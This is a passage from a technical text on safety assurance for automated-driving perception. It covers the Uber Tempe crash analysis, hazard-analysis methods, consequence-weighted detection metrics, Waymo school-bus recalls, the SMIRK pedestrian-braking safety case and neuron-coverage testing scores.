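The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the collision. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and didn't look up for five seconds. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

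The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the collision. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

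The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results are optimistic.

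The unstable labels were dangerous because there was no attentive person or second braking system to back up the software. With both in place, the same error would probably have caused a late, hard stop. Engineers therefore cannot decide whether an error class is safety-critical from the component alone. Uber also corrected the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and told the NTSB that the new version would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

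### Finding error classes before an accident

Engineers have several systematic ways to look for dangerous errors in advance. One is the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a plant into parts and combines each part's parameters, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". If the combination is "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

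In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to computer vision. One entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines the location "light sources", the parameter "number" and the guide word "less". It describes a scene with fewer lights than expected, in which the sensor receives too little light from some areas. That entry fits Tempe, where Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact.

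Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis for a year and produced a list of more than 900 entries. A tester can mark which of the listed hazards a dataset contains. Zendel and colleagues did this for two public datasets used to test stereo matching, which calculates distances from the images of two cameras. Six stereo-matching programs performed worse on the hazards than they did on average. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel and colleagues extended the check to five datasets and nine programs. They again found that images with hazards tended to be difficult, and they listed test cases that all five datasets lacked.

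These results show that the list identifies difficult images, but not which of them are dangerous for a particular car. The list also concentrates on what can go wrong with an image, whereas the fault in Tempe lay between the classifier and the path prediction. A team could have applied the same guide words to that connection. "More changes of label than expected" would have led it to ask what the software does with an object's earlier positions. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and a team that tries every guide word on every connection generates far more questions than it can investigate.

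*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* takes the strict view that a safety-critical test set must contain every known relevant visual effect, and that testers should examine each result instead of an average.

A fault tree works backwards from a hazard. For "the car hits a crossing pedestrian", the tree might require three failures together: the software fails to brake, the operator fails to intervene and the emergency brakes fail. Each failure can have several causes. For example, the software may fail to brake because it doesn't detect the pedestrian, predicts the wrong path or suppresses braking. If the three failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. With invented figures of 1 in 1,000 for the software, 1 in 20 for the operator and 1 in 10 for the emergency brakes, the result is 1 in 200,000. Switching off the emergency brakes raises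 it to 1 in 20,000, and an operator who misses one pedestrian in three raises it further to 1 in 3,000. Independence is doubtful here as well, because an operator who sees the software succeed for weeks may watch the road less.

Fault trees suit components that break, but Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands that control a system. For each command, analysts ask whether it would be hazardous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, end it too soon or continue it too long. For braking, these questions lead directly to "the car brakes too late for a crossing pedestrian", which can happen even if every part works as designed. Analysts then look for misinformation that could cause the late braking, such as a path prediction that treats the pedestrian as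 stationary.

Engineers also need to identify the situations that expose a weakness, which ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions. They start from a known limitation, such as labels that change when a person and an object overlap, and ask where it would matter. Someone pushing a bicycle, a pram or a shopping trolley across a dark road is an obvious candidate. They then use road tests to find conditions nobody has thought of. The analyses can supply the rows of a test plan, but these are no more certain to be complete than Sahu and Carlan's list of defect classes.

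### Four errors of a traffic-sign recogniser

Severity also varies within an error class. The ratings below are illustrative and use the ISO 26262 severity scale, from S0 (harmless) to S3 (possibly fatal).

| Error | Hazard | Mild situation | Bad situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | Car enters a junction without giving way | S0: no other traffic | S3: a lorry is crossing |
| Sign placed on the wrong road, such as a motorway limit applied to the exit | Car takes the exit too fast | S0: straight, dry exit | S3: tight bend in the wet |
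| 30 km/h read as 60 | Car drives at twice the limit | S0: empty street | S3: a child steps out |
| Phantom stop sign | Car brakes hard without cause | S0: nobody behind | S3: a motorcyclist close behind on a motorway |

A false alarm can be at least as dangerous as a miss, as the phantom stop sign shows, although many engineers assume that misses are worse and Sahu and Carlan make a similar remark about stop signs. Suppose a car at 120 km/h brakes for the phantom sign at 7 m/s², and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second vehicle is then 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h, faster than the first, and hits it about 2.4 seconds later at that difference in speed. People in cars usually survive such a collision, but a motorcyclist may not. A car that checks signs against a map could ignore the phantom, since motorways don't have stop signs.

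When a recogniser reads a 30 km/h sign as 60, it has still found the sign and put the box in the right place. The error is therefore neither a miss nor a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and a score for finding signs counts it as a success. But doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, from about 5 to 20 metres at a deceleration of 7 m/s². Reading 60 as 30 mostly inconveniences the driver behind, yet an overall accuracy figure counts both mistakes equally.

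How long a false alarm lasts also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a phantom object that stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds, or 39 successive frames. Thirty-nine phantoms that each lasted one frame would give the same false-alarm count, but a car could filter most of them out. The rule about misses may hold on average for a particular car in town traffic, but it is unsafe for choosing test cases because it would leave out motorway driving.

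### Weighting errors by their consequences

Once engineers know which situations are dangerous, they can build that knowledge into the score. Ordinary recall is one minus the false negative rate. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) describes a picture with four vehicles, of which the detector finds two. Recall is 50% whether it misses the two nearest vehicles or the two farthest. The paper proposes calculating recall separately for groups of objects with different risks of collision, starting with objects that pose an imminent risk.

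*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) instead gives every object a weight that combines its distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and the time to collision. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead is two seconds away, while a vehicle at the same distance moving at 18 m/s is 20 seconds away. The safety-weighted recall is then

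(sum of the weights of detected objects) / (sum of the weights of all objects).

If the four vehicles have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, a detector that misses only the last two gets a score of 1.5/1.8, or 83%, while one that misses only the first two gets 0.3/1.8, or 17%. Weighting false alarms in a similar way gives a weighted version of precision (the share of reported objects that are real).

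Other metrics also account for what would happen in the collision. *EPSM* (2025) makes severity depend on the type of object, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes head-on, rear-end, side-on and diagonal collisions. *USC* (2022) evaluates the box itself and penalises detectors that overestimate the distance. A box one metre too far away is more dangerous than one a metre too near because the car may brake too late. *USC* revealed many unsafe detections that the standard average-precision score did not.

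None of these weights would have been enough in Tempe. Herzberg would have been weighted very highly, but the software would still have received credit for detecting her. The time to collision would also have to be calculated from her true path, because the software did not predict that her path would cross the car's until the last moments.

A planner-centric metric comes closer to measuring how detection errors affect driving. It compares the path that the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, produces from the true objects with the one it produces from the detected objects. Missing a pedestrian in the lane therefore counts far more than missing one on the far pavement, which leaves the path unchanged. The metric might have exposed the fault in Tempe, but only if the planner would have braked when given the correct label and history. If a planner does not account for people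 away from crosswalks even with perfect information, it produces the same dangerous path both times and the measured difference is zero.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested how well such scores predict driving performance by running 16 detectors in a complete driving system in a simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score, which ignores distance but also counts errors in speed and heading, predicted driving better than average precision did. The results also suggest caution about relying on planner-centric metrics alone. A more elaborate safety metric is therefore not necessarily a better guide, although results from one simulator and one driving system may not apply to other cars.

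Critics of weighted scores object that someone has to choose the weights. A planner-centric score can change when the manufacturer updates the planner, even if the detector stays the same, and experts may disagree on whether distance should count twice as much as the direction of travel. A manufacturer could also choose weights that make its product look good. Defenders can reply that leaving a score unweighted is also a choice, since it counts a parked car 80 metres away as much as a child in front of the bumper. They can also check the weights against collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) does this for the USC metric, which needs no access to a planner, by comparing it with collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

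The reply is a convincing defence of weighting in general, but not of any particular set of weights. Reporting recall separately for each risk group avoids part of the problem. A good result on distant objects then cannot offset a bad one on near objects, but someone still has to draw the boundaries between the groups.

### School buses in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers still discover error classes on public roads. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate Waymo driverless taxis that had passed such buses. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars had slowed or stopped for the bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

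Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car drive on. In STPA terms, the car ended its stop too soon. A test that checked only whether the car detected the bus, or whether it stopped, could have passed the faulty release.

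Waymo's tests evidently did not catch the problem before the release. The company found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA noted that the system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, but those miles came before the release, so they are not evidence of how the new software behaves.

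The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This time, human error contributed to the violation. Waymo also told The Independent, for *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, that it had worked with the school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns. This suggests that the software may also have had trouble recognizing the lights.

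In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved different error classes. According to NHTSA, cars in one recall could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, and cars in the other could enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. While it worked on the software, Waymo narrowed the ODD by tightening the weather limits on its service and restricting motorway driving until the cars could handle those situations.

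## Pedestrian emergency braking and its published safety case

Companies rarely publish the reasoning that connects a car's safety goals to the images used to test its detector. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking function that Swedish researchers and automotive companies developed in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, along with the code and data. They conclude that the component meets all its requirements. Their counts support most of this, but also show that it fails one requirement as written and misses one type of pedestrian too often.

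SMIRK's radar first finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds. A neural network then searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. This second network and a few simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, make up the safety cage. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. If not, SMIRK leaves the driver in control.

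The team kept the ODD very small so they could finish the safety case. SMIRK operates on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

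1. Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component, and in what surroundings.
2. They translate these into requirements that a trained model can meet.
3. They specify and collect the data.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify it on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. They check that it still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the running system.

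Engineers do this work alongside development and may return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. For SMIRK, the work produced 34 items of evidence, including documents and datasets.

Under AMLAS, a dataset is sufficient if it satisfies a list of data requirements, which engineers must justify using the component's safety requirements. AMLAS acknowledges that data alone can't guarantee a safe model. Engineers must also argue that the verification images can test the intent of the safety requirements throughout the ODD.

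### Stage 2: from two hazards to numerical limits

The SMIRK team identified two hazards at a workshop. The first is that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake. This could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rates ghost braking as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver can't counteract it.

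Both hazards fall under one system requirement, that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar calculates less than four seconds to a collision, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data.

The team then set numerical limits. The component must find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It may produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images. In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. It must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second. Under further requirements, it must recognise pedestrians regardless of their size, upright pose or appearance.

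None of these limits comes from a tolerable hazard rate. The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues say they confirmed in tests that it suited SMIRK. An earlier study by some of the same researchers inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The team adapted most of the rest from a project on detecting pedestrians at crossings, partly to make the results comparable.

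The four-second threshold has a better justification. It comes from an older braking system, but the team checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is roughly the range in the requirements. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 27 metres to stop, which leaves SMIRK about 2.6 seconds, or 26 images, to recognise the pedestrian.

The safety case assumes that the hazard analysis assigned the right requirements to the component. That assumption doesn't explain why a 7% miss rate is acceptable. To justify the figure, someone would have to work out how often SMIRK can be allowed to fail to brake for a pedestrian, and then what miss rate that allows on a single image.

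### Stage 3: four properties of the data

SMIRK's data requirements fall under four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the task and the ODD | Every image shows a road as the car's camera would see it |
| Completeness | The data cover the full range of conditions | Crossing pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Every box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |
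| Balance | Classes and features have suitable shares | The shares of men, women and children are fair |

A traceability table in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* links these requirements to the component's safety requirements. For the 7% limit on misses, it lists a single data requirement, that the dataset must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The project on crossings had required only "sufficient" examples, and Borg and colleagues removed that word to make the requirements more specific. Nobody could collect examples of every type of pedestrian on real roads, but the simulator has only eight: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker.

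The team ran each of the eight through 616 scenarios. In most of them the pedestrian crosses the road, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the others the pedestrian moves along the road, towards or away from the car. The team also recorded 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road, to test for ghost braking. The car stood still in all the recordings.

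To check the dataset's balance, the team compared it with Swedish accident statistics. Of the people killed in collisions between pedestrians and vehicles, 57% are men, 31% are women and 12% are under 20. The dataset has 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children, because the team added women to reduce a possible gender bias. These shares are closer to those of the people killed than to those of the Swedish population (39%, 38% and 23%), so a failure rate averaged over the dataset does not estimate the failure rate under the operational profile.

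Borg and colleagues made sure that no simulated person appeared in both training and testing. They trained the detector on two men and a woman, and used another man and woman for internal tests. The verification data contain a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker. This is a good test of whether the detector recognises people it has never seen. But only the three datasets together meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian. The verification data contain only three of the eight types, in equal shares, so they also lack the balance that the team calculated for the whole dataset.

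### Stage 5: verification

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification. They used 208,884 images, 202,712 of which show a pedestrian. The full set came from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios and 40 scenarios with a cube or a pyramid.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
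| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. In the later simulator runs, the component took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, so it also comfortably met the speed requirement.

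The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, as it had in the internal tests, where its false-positive rate was 0.42%. With the safety cage, the component met that limit but failed the written requirement on sequences, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of them. The component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, but the verification used a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues don't explain why the two limits differ.

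The 0.21% rate greatly understates how often the detector mistakes a cube or pyramid for a pedestrian. Subtracting the pedestrian images from the totals leaves only about 700 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres that show one of these objects, and the detector on its own reported a pedestrian in roughly 43% of them. If half the images had shown such objects, the same detector would have produced false positives in more than 20% of images. A per-image limit on false positives means little unless engineers also specify how many of the images contain something that could cause one.

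The safety cage rejected all the cubes and pyramids. The 23 remaining false positives were real pedestrians, so braking for them would have been right. The detector had located them poorly, with boxes that overlapped the correct ones by less than half.

### Results by slice

A test slice is a part of the dataset that testers score separately. Borg and colleagues chose eight slices, based on the known weaknesses of detectors and on fairness. The table shows the share of pedestrian images in which the component missed the pedestrian, calculated from Borg and colleagues' counts. All rows except those for distance include pedestrians more than 80 metres away, whom SMIRK is not required to recognise.

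| Slice | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All verification images | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Nearer than 50 m | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male (the construction worker) | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Female (the woman in business clothes) | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

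Borg and colleagues examine the results for children most closely, because the detector did worst on children overall. Nearly all the misses happened beyond 80 metres, where a child occupies only a few pixels. Within 50 metres, the component missed the child in less than 1% of images.

The construction worker is a more serious problem. The safety cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of the worker. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the images within that distance. The component therefore missed the worker in about 9% of the worker's images within 50 metres, more than the 7% the requirement allows. Borg and colleagues don't calculate this figure. They slice the data by distance and by type of pedestrian, but not by both together, and the worker's result over all distances is an unremarkable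 3.8%.

The likely reason is that the second network learned what pedestrians look like from three adults in ordinary clothes, and work clothes look different. The comparison between men and women is also unreliable because the only man is a construction worker and the only woman wears business clothes, so any difference could be due to clothing.

The full chain for the missed-pedestrian hazard looks like this:

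| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and doesn't brake |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Component requirement | Identify the pedestrian whenever a collision is less than four seconds away |
| Numerical limit | Miss at most 7% within 50 m |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian in the ODD |
| Test slices | Nearer than 50 m; male; female; child |
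| Result | 3.2% missed within 50 m overall, but about 9% for the construction worker |

### From images to encounters

A 7% miss rate sounds alarming for a braking system, but it is a rate per image. SMIRK needs to recognise a pedestrian only once to start braking. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians per image and has ten images before braking must start. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is

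0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully correlated, a detector that misses the pedestrian in the first image also misses the other nine, and the chance is 5%. In a million encounters, the first detector would almost certainly never fail, and the second would fail about 50,000 times. Both have the same score per image.

Real detectors lie somewhere in between. A detector might never recognise 1% of pedestrians and independently miss the others in 4% of images. Its miss rate per image is again about 5%, but it fails in 1% of encounters, nearly all of them with the pedestrians it can't recognise.

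SMIRK's results contain some evidence about this. With the safety cage, the component missed 1.95% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. Write p for this rate. If the misses were independent, the share of five-image sequences with at least two of them would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ ≈ 0.4%.

The measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high, so the misses cluster. If they all came in unbroken runs of equal length, away from the start and end of the recordings, runs of about 11 images would match the counts. A run that long lasts just over a second, enough to cover all ten images in the example.

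Once the safety cage has rejected an object, it also rejects that object in every later image, which can make additional images useless. Borg and colleagues adopted this rule because the ODD allows only one object at a time. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the first image and the cage has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the pedestrian, the chance that SMIRK never brakes is 5%, even if the cage's errors are independent. Without the rule, SMIRK would fail to brake only if the cage made the same mistake ten times.

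This matters most for the construction worker. At speeds below 45 km/h, a stationary pedestrian is within 50 metres when the radar's four-second limit applies. If the cage rejects the worker as often in the first image as in other images taken within 50 metres, SMIRK would fail to brake for about one worker in eleven. The rule would be a bad choice for a driverless car. It makes some sense in a driver-assistance system, because the driver can still brake if SMIRK doesn't, but can't prevent ghost braking.

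Engineers can avoid the conversion by scoring whole encounters and reporting the share in which the component failed to recognise the pedestrian in time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. SMIRK's 1,848 recorded scenarios would be too few, and in any case the team chose them from a grid and recorded them from a stationary car.

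### Thirty-eight scenarios with a moving car

For stage 6, the team ran the complete system in the simulator with a moving car. They defined 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, then repeated each with random changes of up to 10% in its numerical settings. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It also passed the repeated scenarios.

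The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight tests counting repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for the worker 9% of the time, there would still be a 47% chance that eight independent tests all succeeded. These runs therefore don't rule out the problem in the image data.

The 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of conditions, although Borg and colleagues report that they do. Six types of pedestrian and five directions of movement already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. In the only scenario with a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, the car started at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. The pedestrian began only 20 metres away, but full braking at 7 m/s² from that distance would have reduced the speed to about 6 m/s. The published results don't explain why the brakes had so little effect.

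In a second scenario, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before hitting a pedestrian who started 15 metres away. The team counts both tests as passed because SMIRK started braking as required. A car can meet the system requirement, which is about braking, and still hit someone.

### Component contracts and four kinds of evidence

A component contract is another way to connect a system's safety goals to a detector. It states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system and its surroundings. A contract for a pedestrian detector has to define what counts as a pedestrian, the distance at which the detector must find one, and how much of the body can be hidden. It might assume that camera images have a known quality and that a later component compares successive detections with radar and lidar. Engineers can then use one component's guarantees to justify another's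 assumptions.

A sample acceptance criterion for pedestrian detection requires a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of inputs for which the detector gives a correct detection with confidence above a threshold, such as 70%. The 95% is acceptable only if a later component catches enough of the other 5%. The equal spread matters as much, and SMIRK would have failed that condition because 92% of its safety cage's wrongful rejections involved just one of three pedestrians.

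Evidence for such a contract falls into four kinds, and SMIRK has some of each:

- Direct estimates of the failure rate, such as the 3.2% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres.
- Tests for particular weaknesses, such as poor generalisation or unfairness. SMIRK's slices belong here.
- Evidence that measures taken during development worked, such as the checks on the training data.
- Evidence that measures taken during operation work, such as the safety cage's rejection of every cube and pyramid.

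Direct estimates are not enough, because a rate measured on a limited number of inputs may not hold for the rest of the ODD. The other kinds of evidence are supposed to justify extending the rate, but they don't provide a formula for doing so. Engineers still have to judge whether a set of slices and data checks makes a 3.2% miss rate credible in the rest of the ODD.

Evidence about the safety cage has to include the harm it does as well as the errors it prevents. The cage reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the car meets pedestrians and other objects, and on whether the driver is paying attention. The driver's attention was also decisive in the Tempe crash.

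### What the simulated images cannot show

Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK only for the simulator and warn that nobody should use it in a real car. Its test images therefore come from the environment it was designed for and, strictly speaking, are not a substitute for real ones. For a claim about SMIRK in the simulator, the test platform is ideal, and the eight types of pedestrian are the whole population.

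For a claim about real roads, the verification data amount to a sample of three people. Even if these three had been drawn at random from all possible pedestrian appearances, and the detector had recognised all of them reliably, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the detector fails on no more than about 63% of appearances. This follows from the formula for failure-free tests, which excludes a failure proportion p only if (1 − p)³ is at most 0.05. The 200,000 images add information about distances and angles, but not about the appearance of other pedestrians.

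Simulated data also cover non-pedestrian objects poorly. The images contain only what someone has put there, and apart from the scripted objects, little changes except the clouds. A real camera records road signs, tree trunks, animals and shadows without anyone having to specify them. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data. Their cubes and pyramids provide little evidence of how often SMIRK would brake for real objects such as bushes.

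The radar is also simplified. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes share a spherical one. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the complete system's results. Members of the team had previously run very similar braking tests in two simulators and found considerable differences, so even a claim about simulated roads may depend on the simulator.

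The simulator labels every pixel correctly, so there are no annotation errors. It can also repeat a scenario with only the pedestrian's clothes changed, which would show whether work clothes cause the rejections. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real cars, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most.

### How an argument about data fails

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. It often begins with "unless", as in "the battery charge is sufficient for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters collected from ten papers into seven categories. One category, the validity of evidence, includes gaps in training data, changes in the data over time, inadequate metrics and untested conditions.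 The paper's examples come from small drones, and in one of them a wind model's training data lacked the wind patterns around tall buildings.

The same questions apply to SMIRK. The verification data are sufficient unless the training data lacked some type of pedestrian, as they lacked the construction worker. The 7% limit protects pedestrians near the car unless the component often misses a particular pedestrian and an average hides those misses. The scenarios cover the ODD unless they omit a direction of movement, and only one scenario has someone walking or running straight towards the car.

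A defeater can also target the reasoning rather than the data. Gohar and colleagues list the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. SMIRK's safety case comes close to this fallacy because its claim that every type of pedestrian is safe rests on the overall result and the children's results. Correct labels and more images of the same three people would not fix that inference. A table of results for each pedestrian type at each distance would have exposed the error.

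Searching for defeaters is most useful when someone who didn't write the safety case does it, since writers tend to look for confirmation. But a team can't use the list of categories to show that its search is complete. Gohar and colleagues based the list on six safety arguments, some of them their own, and acknowledge that relying on published cases may reinforce familiar patterns and miss new risks. As with Sahu and Carlan's defect classes, a team using the list must still decide when to stop searching.

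A defeater also creates more work on the data. Paterson and colleagues expect engineers who find a violation during verification to revise the requirements, collect more data and improve the model. For SMIRK, this would mean adding people in work clothes to the training data. The team would then need someone else in work clothes for a new verification dataset, but it has already used all eight of the simulator's pedestrians.

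## Neuron coverage and other adequacy scores taken from the network

Sahu and Carlan's method and SMIRK's safety case both depend on lists of conditions or pedestrian types that people draw up in advance. Since 2017, software-testing researchers have tried to avoid such lists by running the test images through the trained network, recording what its neurons do, and calculating a score for how thoroughly the images have tested it. Most of these scores need no labels and no description of the road.

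Such a score is useful only if datasets that score higher also reveal more faults. Experiments have had conflicting results, and much of the conflict seems to come from the number of images in the datasets.

### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Each neuron calculates one number from its inputs, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a threshold for at least one test image.

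Take a toy pedestrian detector that receives two numbers between 0 and 1 for each image: how upright the object is (u) and how strongly it contrasts with the background (c). It has three neurons,

A = max(0, u + c − 1), B = max(0, u − c), C = max(0, c − u),

and it reports a pedestrian if A is above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, which *DeepXplore* also used, three images cover all the neurons:

| Image | u | c | A | B | C | Covered so far |
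|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a light coat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Lamp post in shadow | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| White line on the road | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 3 of 3 |

The detector gets all three images right and neuron coverage is 100%. But a pedestrian in a dark coat at night could also have u = 0.9 and c = 0.2. A would then be only 0.1, and the detector would miss the pedestrian. Adding that image to the dataset would not raise coverage, because the lamp post has already activated neuron B.

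In *DeepXplore*, ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute all of a network's code, while neuron coverage stayed below 34%. This is a good argument against code coverage, but it doesn't show that measuring neuron coverage helps find faults. A small number of inputs can also be enough to reach full neuron coverage. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes a demonstration in which 25 random images of handwritten digits, with small adjustments to the neuron values, reached 100%.

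Later variants are harder to satisfy fully. For k-multisection coverage, testers record each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data, divide that range into k sections, and count the sections that the test images reach. If all three neurons in the example range from 0 to 1 and k is 5, each neuron has values in the first and fourth sections only, so the three images cover 6 of 15 sections, or 40%. Boundary coverage counts values outside the training range. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one image.

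### Surprise, learned features, boundaries and mutants

Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's internal activations are from those seen in training. In one version, testers take the input's activations in a late layer and find the distance to the closest activations from a training input. Suppose developers had trained the toy detector on only the first and third images. The lamp post's activations (0.1, 0.7, 0) are 0.85 away from those of the pedestrian and 0.99 away from those of the white line, so its surprise is 0.85. A second version estimates how likely the activations are, given those in training. To turn surprise into coverage, testers divide the range of surprise values into buckets and count the buckets that contain at least one test image. The runtime monitor in the stop-sign experiment makes a similar comparison but uses the distance to reject inputs in operation.

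Input distribution coverage uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers. Testers treat these numbers as features and count combinations of their values, much as Sahu and Carlan counted combinations of labelled conditions. Testers don't have to name the features, but they also don't know what each one represents. Before counting, the method filters out images that don't resemble the autoencoder's training data. If that data contained no fog, the filter may discard foggy images, which then can't raise the score.

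Decision-boundary coverage measures how well the test images cover inputs on which the network is close to changing its answer. To find such inputs, testers can, for instance, take one picture that the network calls a stop sign and another that it calls a speed limit sign, then repeatedly halve the distance between them until they find the point where the answer changes.
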